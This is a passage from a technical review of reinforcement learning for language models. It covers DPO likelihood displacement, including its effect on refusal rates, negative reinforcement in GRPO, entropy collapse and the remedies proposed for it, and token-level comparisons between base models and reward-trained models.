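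In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench test set. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests had dropped from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

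For over 70 per cent of the requests, both answers were refusals. Training on such a pair pushes down one refusal and favours the other, much as it might favour "No" over "Never", and probability moved to answers that complied. Refusals also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two compliant answers.

Razin and colleagues tried three fixes, and all prevented the drop. One kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Another added a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which raises the preferred answer directly. The third replaced the models' answers with a more varied set that people had labelled. Filtering raised refusal rates more than the added term did, but it stopped working when they kept more than about 15 per cent of the pairs, so it discards most of the data. They also note that DPO generally improves instruction-following, which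 suggests that displacement is often harmless there. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes changing the optimiser instead of the data, so that it avoids the directions in which the loss curves most sharply.

### Penalties on a model's own mistakes

Policy-gradient training also penalises answers with a negative advantage, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about the effect. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that negative feedback speeds up an irreversible collapse, because most of the probability taken from penalised tokens goes to tokens that were already likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula but see this as a benefit, because the probability goes to alternatives that were already plausible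 under the model.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each. One version learned only from its correct answers and another only from its wrong ones. They then measured how many test problems each version solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256:

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
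|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Training with penalties alone achieved almost all of GRPO's gain at one attempt on MATH, with no loss at 256 attempts. The AIME has just 30 problems, so the differences in its last column come from only one to three problems. Entropy stayed near its original level with penalties alone but dropped quickly when the model learned only from correct answers. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same contrast in entropy for open-ended questions.

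The two views are compatible because the effect of a penalty depends on how likely the penalised token was. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that a small cut to a single logit raises the entropy *H* if the token's probability is above exp(−*H*), and lowers it otherwise. This threshold is one divided by the effective number of choices. In the four-token example it is 0.39, so only A is above it. A full policy-gradient step also moves the other logits and shifts the threshold somewhat, but penalising A still raises the entropy and penalising any other token still lowers it, as the first table in this section shows.

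A model that learns from its own samples must write a token before training can penalise it. It writes A in 60 per cent of draws and D in 2 per cent, and one penalty on D would cut D to about one draw in 200. DPO on a fixed set of pairs can keep penalising D however rarely the model writes it. Wang and colleagues also show that if all sampled tokens received the same small penalty, entropy would not change on average. The effect on entropy therefore depends on which tokens appear in the wrong answers. Penalising the most likely token when it leads to a mistake spreads probability out, but if that token is right and B is wrong, penalising B makes the most likely token even more likely.

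Penalties should therefore preserve variety best on problems that the model usually gets wrong. On problems it usually gets right, they are more likely to squeeze probability onto the answers it already favors. GRPO gives penalties the most weight on these problems, since one wrong answer among eight has an advantage of −2.65. Zhu and colleagues instead gave every wrong answer the same reward of −1. Their method also makes no further updates from a problem once the model stops getting it wrong.

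In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) strengthened or weakened the updates for the most likely fifth and the least likely fifth of tokens while training a Qwen mathematics model. Stronger penalties on likely tokens raised entropy, and stronger penalties on unlikely tokens lowered it. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on its mistakes, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text, because the penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens without directing it to particular alternatives.

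*Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that rewards sustain useful entropy while penalties remove noise from failed answers. The formula is also consistent with this if the failed answers contain many unlikely tokens and the successful ones include some good but rare tokens.

Penalizing a wrong answer can hold back similar correct answers even when all the answers are sampled from the current model. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, applied a single GRPO update to one question at a time in three small models. For many questions, the correct answers barely gained probability or even lost some. Their gains were often several times larger without the penalties. In the worst cases, the penalized answers were nearly right, or right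 but in the wrong format, so the penalty also lowered the probability of reasoning they shared with the correct answers.

Removing all penalties still lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average test score by 1.3 per cent. Deng and colleagues instead weakened the penalty only on the tokens in a wrong answer that most held back the probability of correct answers, and this improved on GRPO in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, because a model can learn more from near misses than from obvious errors. However, near misses can also be the most harmful answers to penalise as a whole, since only a few of their tokens are wrong.

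How much squeezing contributes to the overall loss of variety in reward training is less clear. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, consider it a root cause, pointing out that the share of AIME problems a Qwen model solved in 128 attempts did not rise steadily during GRPO training. But reinforcing common correct answers would have the same effect, and Zhu and colleagues' version that learned only from correct answers, with no penalties, lost the most at 256 attempts. As a remedy, Huo and colleagues alternate GRPO with training the model to imitate a sample of its own answers, chosen to favour unlikely ones. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score at 128 attempts on BRUMO, another competition, by 10 points to 63.3 per cent.

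## Why token entropy collapses when models are trained to reason

When developers train a model on problems with checkable answers, its average next-token entropy usually drops steeply in the first few hundred steps and then stays close to zero. This is called entropy collapse. Accuracy tends to level off around the same time, so many researchers suspect that the model stops improving because it no longer generates anything new. In May 2025, Cui and colleagues measured both trends in a range of models, fitted a formula relating accuracy to entropy, and derived a condition under which an update lowers entropy.

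### A formula linking entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, these shares had reached 94 and 93 per cent.

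Within each run, accuracy *R* on test problems followed the average token entropy *H* closely:

$$R = -a\,\exp(H) + b$$

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to the run. The effective number of choices per token is exp(*H*), and accuracy rises linearly as that number falls. Entropy cannot go below zero, where exp(*H*) is 1, so the formula implies a ceiling on accuracy of *b* − *a*. Suppose a model starts at 0.25 nats with an accuracy of 20 per cent and reaches 30 per cent at 0.15 nats. Then *a* is 0.82, *b* is 1.25, and the ceiling is 43 per cent.

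Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three training algorithms that estimate advantages differently produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that *a* and *b* depend on the model and its training data. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both constants changed smoothly with model size.

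The exact shape of the curve is less certain than these forecasts suggest. When entropy is between 0 and 0.25 nats, exp(*H*) differs from a straight line by at most about 3 per cent of its range, so a linear formula would fit almost as well. Cui and colleagues warn that the relationship may not be universal, because other groups saw different entropy patterns when they used different starting models or took training answers from another source.

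### Why entropy falls

Suppose an update changes the logits at one position by small amounts Δ*z*, with a probability-weighted average of $\overline{\Delta z}$. Each token's probability then changes by about $p_i(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z})$. Putting this into the entropy formula gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_i p_i\,(\Delta z_i - \overline{\Delta z})\,\log p_i = -\mathrm{Cov}(\log p,\, \Delta z)$$

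The changes in the logarithms contribute nothing in total because the probability changes add up to zero. This leaves a covariance between the tokens' log-probabilities and their logit changes. When likely tokens tend to get larger logit increases than unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

The policy gradient scales each token's expected logit change by the token's probability, so likely tokens get larger changes. If they are also the better tokens, the covariance between probability and logit change grows further.

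In the four-token example, where A and C are correct, the tokens' log-probabilities are −0.51, −1.20, −2.53 and −3.91. The expected changes in their logits for a step size of 1 are +0.192, −0.204, +0.026 and −0.014. The covariance between the log-probabilities and the logit changes is 0.064, so entropy should fall by about 0.064 nats per unit of step size. A step of size 1 actually lowers it by 0.077 nats, from 0.95 to 0.87. The two figures differ because the formula is exact only for very small steps.

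The total hides opposite effects from different draws:

| Token drawn | How often | Advantage | Entropy change per draw | Weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.32 | −0.045 | −0.027 |
| B | 0.30 | −0.68 | −0.136 | −0.041 |
| C | 0.08 | +0.32 | +0.080 | +0.006 |
| D | 0.02 | −0.68 | −0.124 | −0.002 |
| Total | | | | −0.064 |

Rewarding C raises entropy, but the model samples C too rarely for this to offset the other updates. Nearly two thirds of the fall in entropy comes from penalties on B, which push probability towards A.

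Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, give the exact condition. Rewarding a drawn token *k* raises entropy, to first order, if

$$p_k(\log p_k + H) < \sum_i p_i^2(\log p_i + H)$$

and lowers it if the inequality points the other way. In the example the right side is 0.123. The left side is 0.262 for A and negative for the other three tokens, so a reward for any token except A raises entropy. Penalties have the opposite effect. In most cases the outcome depends on whether the token's probability is below exp(−*H*), the threshold from the previous section.

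A rare token can also raise the average entropy if it is the only correct one. If only C were correct, the expected update would raise entropy by 0.020 nats per unit of step size, because it would move probability from A to C. Entropy would stop rising once C became dominant. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified model in which training shifts probability among solution strategies. In this model, entropy rises before it falls if and only if the more successful strategies start out with lower probabilities.

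Real models mostly start in the opposite situation. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and treated each whole answer as a single choice, the covariance stayed positive throughout, and entropy fell fastest when the covariance was largest. The covariance was higher on easy problems, where the model's likelier answers were usually right, than on hard ones. Entropy therefore collapses early partly because the base model already gives correct answers high probability.

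The formula treats each position separately, but the model uses the same weights for all of them. Rewarding a likely token can therefore also make the model more confident on unrelated texts. Tomihari suggests this may explain part of the loss of variety.

### How clipping holds back rare tokens

The upper clipping limit in PPO and GRPO, usually a ratio of 1.2, restricts rare tokens most. A token with a probability of 0.01 loses its gradient once it rises above 0.012. A token at 0.90 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the limit, which is impossible, and the same is true of any token that starts above about 0.83. Likely tokens can therefore keep gaining probability after rare ones have stopped.

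*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the tokens stopped by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. Its fix, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. A token at 0.01 can then reach 0.0128, instead of 0.012, before it loses its gradient. This difference compounds over batches. If a token's probability rose exactly to the limit in every batch, it would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 batches with the old limit and 16 with the new one.

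In DAPO's main experiment, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with plain GRPO scored 30 per cent on the 2024 AIME. Ignoring answers that hit the length limit during training raised the score to 36, and adding Clip-Higher raised it to 38. Three further changes brought it to 50. The largest gain, 8 points, came from replacing problems on which all sampled answers were right or all were wrong. The gains depend on the order of the changes, but they suggest that Clip-Higher improved accuracy only modestly, even though it clearly raised entropy.

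Clipping can lower entropy even when the reward contains no information. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) splits the first-order change in entropy into one part from the rewards and one from each clipping limit. With random rewards, the part from the rewards averages to zero. The upper limit still lowers entropy because it cancels rewards that would have spread probability to rare tokens, while the lower limit raises entropy because it cancels penalties that would have made those tokens even rarer. The directions of these effects depend on pretrained models putting most of their probability on a few tokens at each position, and would not hold for every distribution.

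The lower limit is therefore a second way to control entropy. Moving it closer to 1 cancels more penalties and keeps entropy higher. DAPO kept it at 0.8 because lowering it further was expected to drive the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

But clipping is not the main cause of collapse. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B twice, once with eight updates per batch and once with one. With one update, every ratio is 1, so nothing is clipped. In both runs, entropy fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps.

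### Changing only the updates that matter most

Cui and colleagues' remedies act on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. To measure each sampled token's contribution, they subtract the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiply the two differences. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, this product averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02 per cent.

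Clip-Cov picks 2 in every 10,000 tokens at random from those with a product between 1 and 5, and removes them from the update. KL-Cov adds a penalty on the tokens with the largest products for moving away from the model that wrote the answers. The penalty applies to 2 in 1,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 2 in 10,000 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

Cui and colleagues mostly describe collapse as the reinforcement of likely tokens, but their remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, must act largely on unlikely ones. A token's log-probability can be above the batch average by at most the average entropy, typically a few tenths of a nat, but it can be several nats below. With eight answers in a group, advantages lie between −2.65 and 2.65. When the product of the log-probability difference and the advantage reaches 5, the token is therefore almost always an unlikely one in a wrong answer.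 For example, a token with a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of −1.29 has a product of about 5.6 when the average log-probability is −0.3. Both remedies thus mainly limit penalties on rare tokens, the kind of update that produces the squeezing effect.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 7B average | 32B average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 |
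|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 22.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 30.8 |

Once entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. KL-Cov's accuracy gain was much larger in the bigger model, perhaps because that model had more good solutions that it rarely used. Clip-Higher did nearly as well on the 2024 AIME, but its training later became unstable and its accuracy declined.

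Xu and colleagues' method, OPEFO, adjusts all updates instead of a selected few. It estimates how much each sampled token's update will raise or lower entropy, then strengthens the entropy-raising updates and weakens the entropy-lowering ones so that their total effects cancel. In the four-token example, draws of C, which raise entropy, contribute 0.006, and the other draws, which lower it, contribute 0.070. OPEFO would therefore multiply updates from draws of C by 1.83 and all the others by 0.17. On six mathematics benchmarks and two base models, OPEFO had the best overall results among the methods tested, which included Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov.

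An exact balance would keep entropy constant, which may not be desirable throughout training. Chen and colleagues let the clipping limits vary with a token's probability and the stage of training. For rare tokens, loosening the upper limit raises entropy and loosening the lower limit reduces it. One of their schedules raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second. Another lets entropy swing within a band that narrows over time. Chen and colleagues report that these schedules prevented collapse and improved accuracy on several benchmarks.

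### Sampling noise lowers entropy too

The covariance describes the average update, but training computes each update from random samples. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang and colleagues, October 2026) argues that this randomness lowers entropy by itself.

Huang and colleagues consider training without a baseline in which every answer earns a reward of 1. Because the rewards are equal, the average update is zero. But each update still makes the sampled answer more likely, and the next answer is sampled from the updated model, so chance gains affect later samples. They call this variance accumulation. It resembles genetic drift, in which one variant can take over a small population by chance even though it is no fitter than the others.

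Surprisingly, the same happens when every answer earns −1. Penalties fall most often on likely tokens, which should spread probability out. But the average update is still zero, and the noise is just as large. The four-token example shows how entropy can fall on average in both cases. It starts at 0.95 nats, and the table gives its value after one step of size 1:

| Token drawn | How often | After a reward of 1 | After a reward of −1 |
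|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.08 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| D | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| Average | | 0.86 | 0.89 |

With penalties, entropy rises in 60 per cent of draws but falls by more in the other 40 per cent. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern, with sudden large drops in entropy, when they trained a language model with penalties.

Their theorem requires entropy to be a concave function of the model's weights along every possible update, meaning that its curve bends downwards. A real network may not satisfy this. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) supports part of the argument with an independent calculation. For a distribution over 1,000 tokens with equal advantages, average entropy changed by almost the same amount under rewards and penalties, but only when the sampler used the model's exact probabilities.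 Removing unlikely tokens before sampling, as top-p sampling does, added a drift that lowered entropy under rewards and raised it under penalties.

It is uncertain how much of the collapse in practice comes from noise. Making the step size ten times smaller cuts the effect of noise about a hundredfold, because that effect scales with the square of the step size, but it cuts the effect of the covariance only about tenfold. Averaging over many answers also reduces the noise. Huang and colleagues found that baselines, which reduce noise, slowed the fall in entropy. Noise matters most when competing answers earn the same reward, as the numbers 1 and 2 did in GX-Chen and colleagues' test.

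### Protecting variety among correct answers

Some of the fall in entropy is harmless. Huang and colleagues split the entropy of whole answers into three parts, where ρ is the share of correct answers and *h*(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong:

$$H = h(\rho) + \rho\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-\rho)\,H_{\text{wrong}}$$

In their experiments, the wrong answers had several times the entropy of the correct ones. Suppose wrong answers have 120 nats of entropy and correct answers have 40. If accuracy rises from 20 to 70 per cent, total entropy falls from about 105 to 65 nats because the model gives fewer wrong answers, even if the correct answers remain as varied as before.

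This is a simple explanation for part of the link between entropy and accuracy. But it cannot explain why pass@k falls at large *k*, which requires a loss of variety among the correct answers. An ordinary KL penalty resists both that loss and the useful shift from wrong answers to right ones.

Huang and colleagues' conditional KL penalty counteracts only the loss of variety among correct answers, and it doesn't change the rewards of wrong answers. For each correct answer in a group, the program computes the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its reference probability. It then subtracts the average of these values over the group's correct answers, multiplies by a coefficient β, and subtracts the result from the answer's reward.

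Suppose training has raised A's probability from 0.60 to 0.91 and lowered C's from 0.08 to 0.04, and a group contains one of each. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are +0.42 and −0.69, and their average is −0.14. With β at 0.1, A's reward falls by 0.055 and C's rises by 0.055. If both probabilities had risen by the same factor, neither reward would change. The penalty therefore favours the reference model with its wrong answers removed, which is also the optimum that Dymetman derived for a very small ordinary penalty.

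Huang and colleagues tested the penalty by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems for up to 20 passes through the data. A conditional penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved the entropy of correct answers about as well as an ordinary penalty of 0.3, with consistently higher accuracy. Training without a penalty gave the best accuracy on problems similar to the training set, but performance collapsed on a much harder competition set. These results are promising, but they come from one small model. The method needs at least two correct answers in a group, so it has no effect on the hardest problems.

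### Does low entropy cause the plateau?

Low entropy can stop learning because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, and identical answers earn the same reward. For a problem with success rate *p*, the expected variance of rewards in a group of *g* answers is *p*(1 − *p*)(*g* − 1)/*g*, which falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a cycle in which low entropy makes correct answers rare, groups then contain only wrong answers, and the model gets no signal to help it recover. At a success rate of 8.3 per cent, half of all groups of eight contain no correct answer.

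But accuracy can level off for other reasons. Groups also lose their signal when the model has mastered a problem, and DAPO's developers found that the share of such problems kept growing during training. Liu's model also shows why the ceiling in the 2025 formula may be misleading. Liu derives a more general relationship,

$$b - R = a\,\exp(H/\kappa)$$

in which κ depends on how many strategies are nearly as good as the best one, and Cui and colleagues' formula is the case κ = 1. The result holds only for a middle stretch of training, with a different law at the end, so extending the curve to zero entropy may give the wrong ceiling. Liu's *H* is also the entropy over strategies, which need not move with the entropy over tokens.

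Raising entropy should help if low entropy is the main obstacle, but the results are mixed. Cui and colleagues tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spread-out distributions. Bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 held entropy steady but gave no better accuracy than the other settings. A KL penalty towards the reference model also held entropy steady, but it reduced accuracy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that a bonus applied only when entropy is below a target reduced collapse, but the target needed careful tuning.

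*HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports similar results for training on only a few examples. A simple bonus often produced incoherent text. Other methods kept entropy at moderate levels but performed much worse than the paper's own method, which copies how entropy changes over time on more general data.

Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and OPEFO raised both entropy and accuracy. But they also change which tokens the model learns from, so the accuracy gains may come from better updates rather than higher entropy. Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level they set with their methods and accuracy. The evidence so far suggests that near-zero entropy can prevent further learning, but that a model's entropy does not determine how much it can still learn.

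Too much entropy can also make training fail. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines runs of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B in which the reward suddenly collapsed. The models were trained on either mathematics or questions about tables and text. In all four combinations of model and dataset, entropy rose sharply as the reward fell. The researchers chose settings that were known to fail, so the results do not show how common such failures are.

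They then removed every token update predicted to raise entropy by more than a set amount, and all four runs remained stable to the end of the test. When they also removed the updates that lowered entropy most, the runs collapsed even earlier than with no filter. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemma3-4B collapsed at about 250 steps instead of 500. In these runs, the entropy-lowering updates that other researchers try to weaken kept training stable.

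## Which tokens change when a model is trained on correct answers

Average entropy can fall because every prediction becomes slightly more certain or because a few predictions change a lot. Running the base model and the trained model over the same text and comparing their predictions token by token can distinguish these cases. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison and found that most predictions hardly changed. It also found that replacing a small share of the base model's tokens with the trained model's was enough to reproduce the gain in accuracy.

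### Comparing two predictions

The main comparison starts from the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two models that other developers had trained from it with rewards for correct answers. One used DAPO. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter limits on change. Each trained model wrote 32 answers to every AIME problem. At each position in these answers, the researchers gave the base and trained models the same text so far and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their next-token distributions *p* and *q*:

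$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

Unlike KL divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same whichever model comes first, never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), and stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. The last property matters here because both distributions were truncated with top-p 0.7 before they were compared, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. The same truncation was used to generate the answers.

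The truncation affects what counts as a change. In the four-token example, it keeps A and B, with rescaled probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. If training swaps the probabilities of A and B, the divergence is 0.06. If training raises A from 0.60 to 0.72, the truncation keeps only A and the divergence is 0.13. A further rise from 0.72 to 0.99 would give a divergence of zero, because A is the only token kept in both cases. The measure can therefore miss much of the sharpening that lowers entropy. Meng and colleagues repeated the comparison with estimates of the full distributions and still found almost no divergence at most positions.

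### Where the changes are

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83 per cent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from about 8 per cent to 45 per cent with DAPO and to 26 per cent with SimpleRL. Three other base models, including one from Mistral, showed similar patterns.

The softmax function explains part of this stability. If a token's logit rises by a small amount δ while the others stay the same, its probability *p* rises by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. The rise is about 0.24δ for a token at 0.60 but only 0.01δ for one at 0.99. Many positions in a mathematical answer have one nearly certain token, so a modest change to the logits barely changes the probabilities there.

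Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions than reward training did. The researchers fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 examples from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and the divergence was higher throughout the text. In another comparison, with the same amount of data and number of steps, fine-tuning changed the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model 2.4 times as much as reward training did. Training a model to imitate another model's answers raises the probabilities of tokens that the base model would seldom choose, whereas reward training mostly reinforces tokens that the model already samples.

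The average divergence was highest at the start of an answer, fell through the middle and rose slightly near the end, where the model formats its result and stops. Individual answers had large changes scattered throughout. Changed positions often held connecting words and terms used in reasoning, while numbers and operators were more common at unchanged positions. The word alone does not reliably show whether a position changed, because "the" was among the most frequent words at changed positions but most of its occurrences showed little divergence.

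### Mostly familiar alternatives

Meng and colleagues then looked only at positions with a divergence above 0.1. At about 30 per cent of them, the two models still had the same most likely token, and only the probabilities differed. The trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in over 80 per cent of cases for DAPO and over 90 per cent for SimpleRL. The base model had given that token a probability below 1 per cent in only about 5 per cent of cases for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL.

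Training on a model's own samples would tend to produce this pattern, because rare tokens are seldom sampled and so are seldom rewarded. The researchers point out that the rare promotions could still matter, since they were more common in the stronger model.

These figures come from text written by the trained models. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on answers written by base models. In four pairs of Qwen models, the trained model's most probable token differed from the base model's at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions. At those positions, the trained model's top token had an average rank of between 2.1 and 2.4 in the base model.

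### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the changed positions matter, Meng and colleagues let two models write one answer together, a procedure they call cross-sampling. One is the main model and the other supplies occasional tokens:

1. Give both models the same text so far and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their next-token distributions.
2. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, draw the next token from the second model. Otherwise, draw it from the main model.
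3. Add the token to the text and repeat until the answer ends or reaches 8,000 tokens.

The researchers also limited the number of tokens drawn from the second model. Once that limit was reached, the main model finished alone. They raised the limit step by step to see how accuracy changed. In the forward version, the base model was the main model and received tokens from the trained one. The reverse version swapped their roles. The thresholds for the Qwen models ranged from 0.03 to 0.1.

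| Test and trained model | Main model | Tokens replaced per answer | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base | 13 | 1.53% | 5.3% | over 14% |
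| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained | 31 | 4.73% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base | 230 | 6.47% | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained | 181 | 9.89% | 32% | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2024, replacing fewer than 4 per cent of the base model's tokens with SimpleRL's raised its accuracy to SimpleRL's level. Replacing about 5 per cent of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's removed the gain. The base model's substitutes were mostly plausible words. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements grew, so no single token was responsible for the whole effect.

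The table counts only draws that changed the token. The second model often produced the same token the main model would have, and including those cases raises the first row from 3.86 to 7.58 per cent. On AIME 2025, the base model with SimpleRL's tokens scored slightly higher than SimpleRL itself, but the difference could be due to chance.

A low enough threshold guarantees that the combined model will be about as accurate as the second model. If the procedure used KL divergence and a threshold ε, the combined model's divergence from the second model over a whole answer would be at most ε times the average number of tokens left to the main model. For 950 such tokens and a threshold of 0.03, this limit is 28.5 nats, which is far too loose to guarantee similar accuracy, so the experiment's result does not follow from the mathematics alone.

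Akgül and colleagues ran a version in which the base and trained models always take their most likely token. Using the trained model's token wherever the two disagree must then reproduce the trained model's answer, so the exact recovery they report is unsurprising. Their controls are more informative. Inserting random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens at the same positions did no better than the base model alone, and often did worse. In another test, they used the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats, whether or not the two models disagreed. This matched the trained model's accuracy for one pair of models and came close for another.

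### How much depends on the opening

The first few tokens of an answer can account for much of the accuracy gained from reward training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, an open model with public training data. They made the base model begin with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", then let it continue. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 problems rose from 42 to 78 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the reward-trained version. In their own training run, rewards raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. When made to start with "Alright", Qwen3-14B matched its reward-trained version on four mathematics tests, including AIME 2024.

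Opening with "okay" works because of what follows the word in the training data. It began 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of text prediction. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of these data and repeated that stage. Opening with "Chicken" then gave 37.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 2.4 per cent after training on the unedited data. Reward training can therefore have a large effect by making one opening more likely, if the base model has already learned what usually follows it.

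The opening explained less of the gain in a smaller Qwen model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 120 AIME problems to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained using GRPO. They used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, and sampled every other token from the base model.

| Method | Accuracy in one attempt |
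|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Trained model's first choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model supplied about 4 per cent of the tokens, and these recovered 90 per cent of its gain. "Alright" alone recovered 35 per cent of the gain. The trained model's tokens were nearly twice as frequent in the first tenth of an answer as in the second half, a pattern similar to that in the larger Qwen models.

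One example shows how a later token can help. The problem is to count the pairs of integers that satisfy an equation whose solutions fall into two families, one with 51 pairs and the other with 67. The combined model added these to get 118. The base model's most likely next token would have started a new section, but the trained model supplied "Wait". The combined model then checked for overlap, found that both families included (0, 0), and gave the correct answer, 117. The base model had failed this problem in all 16 attempts.

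In 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had never solved, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2 per cent were openings or pauses such as "Wait". The share of tokens that matter may therefore be well below 4 per cent.

A base model and its trained version can agree at nearly every position of a given text and still write very different answers on their own. When the base model is given an answer that begins in the trained model's style, it tends to continue in that style. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found that the two models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens and then stayed close.

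### Forking tokens and confident tokens

The study of Qwen3-8B's token entropies from the first section, by Wang, Yu and colleagues, called the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy "forking tokens", because they often decide where the reasoning goes next. The researchers then trained models with DAPO but used only the gradients from the top fifth in each batch. The table gives average accuracy over 16 attempts:

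| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top fifth | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
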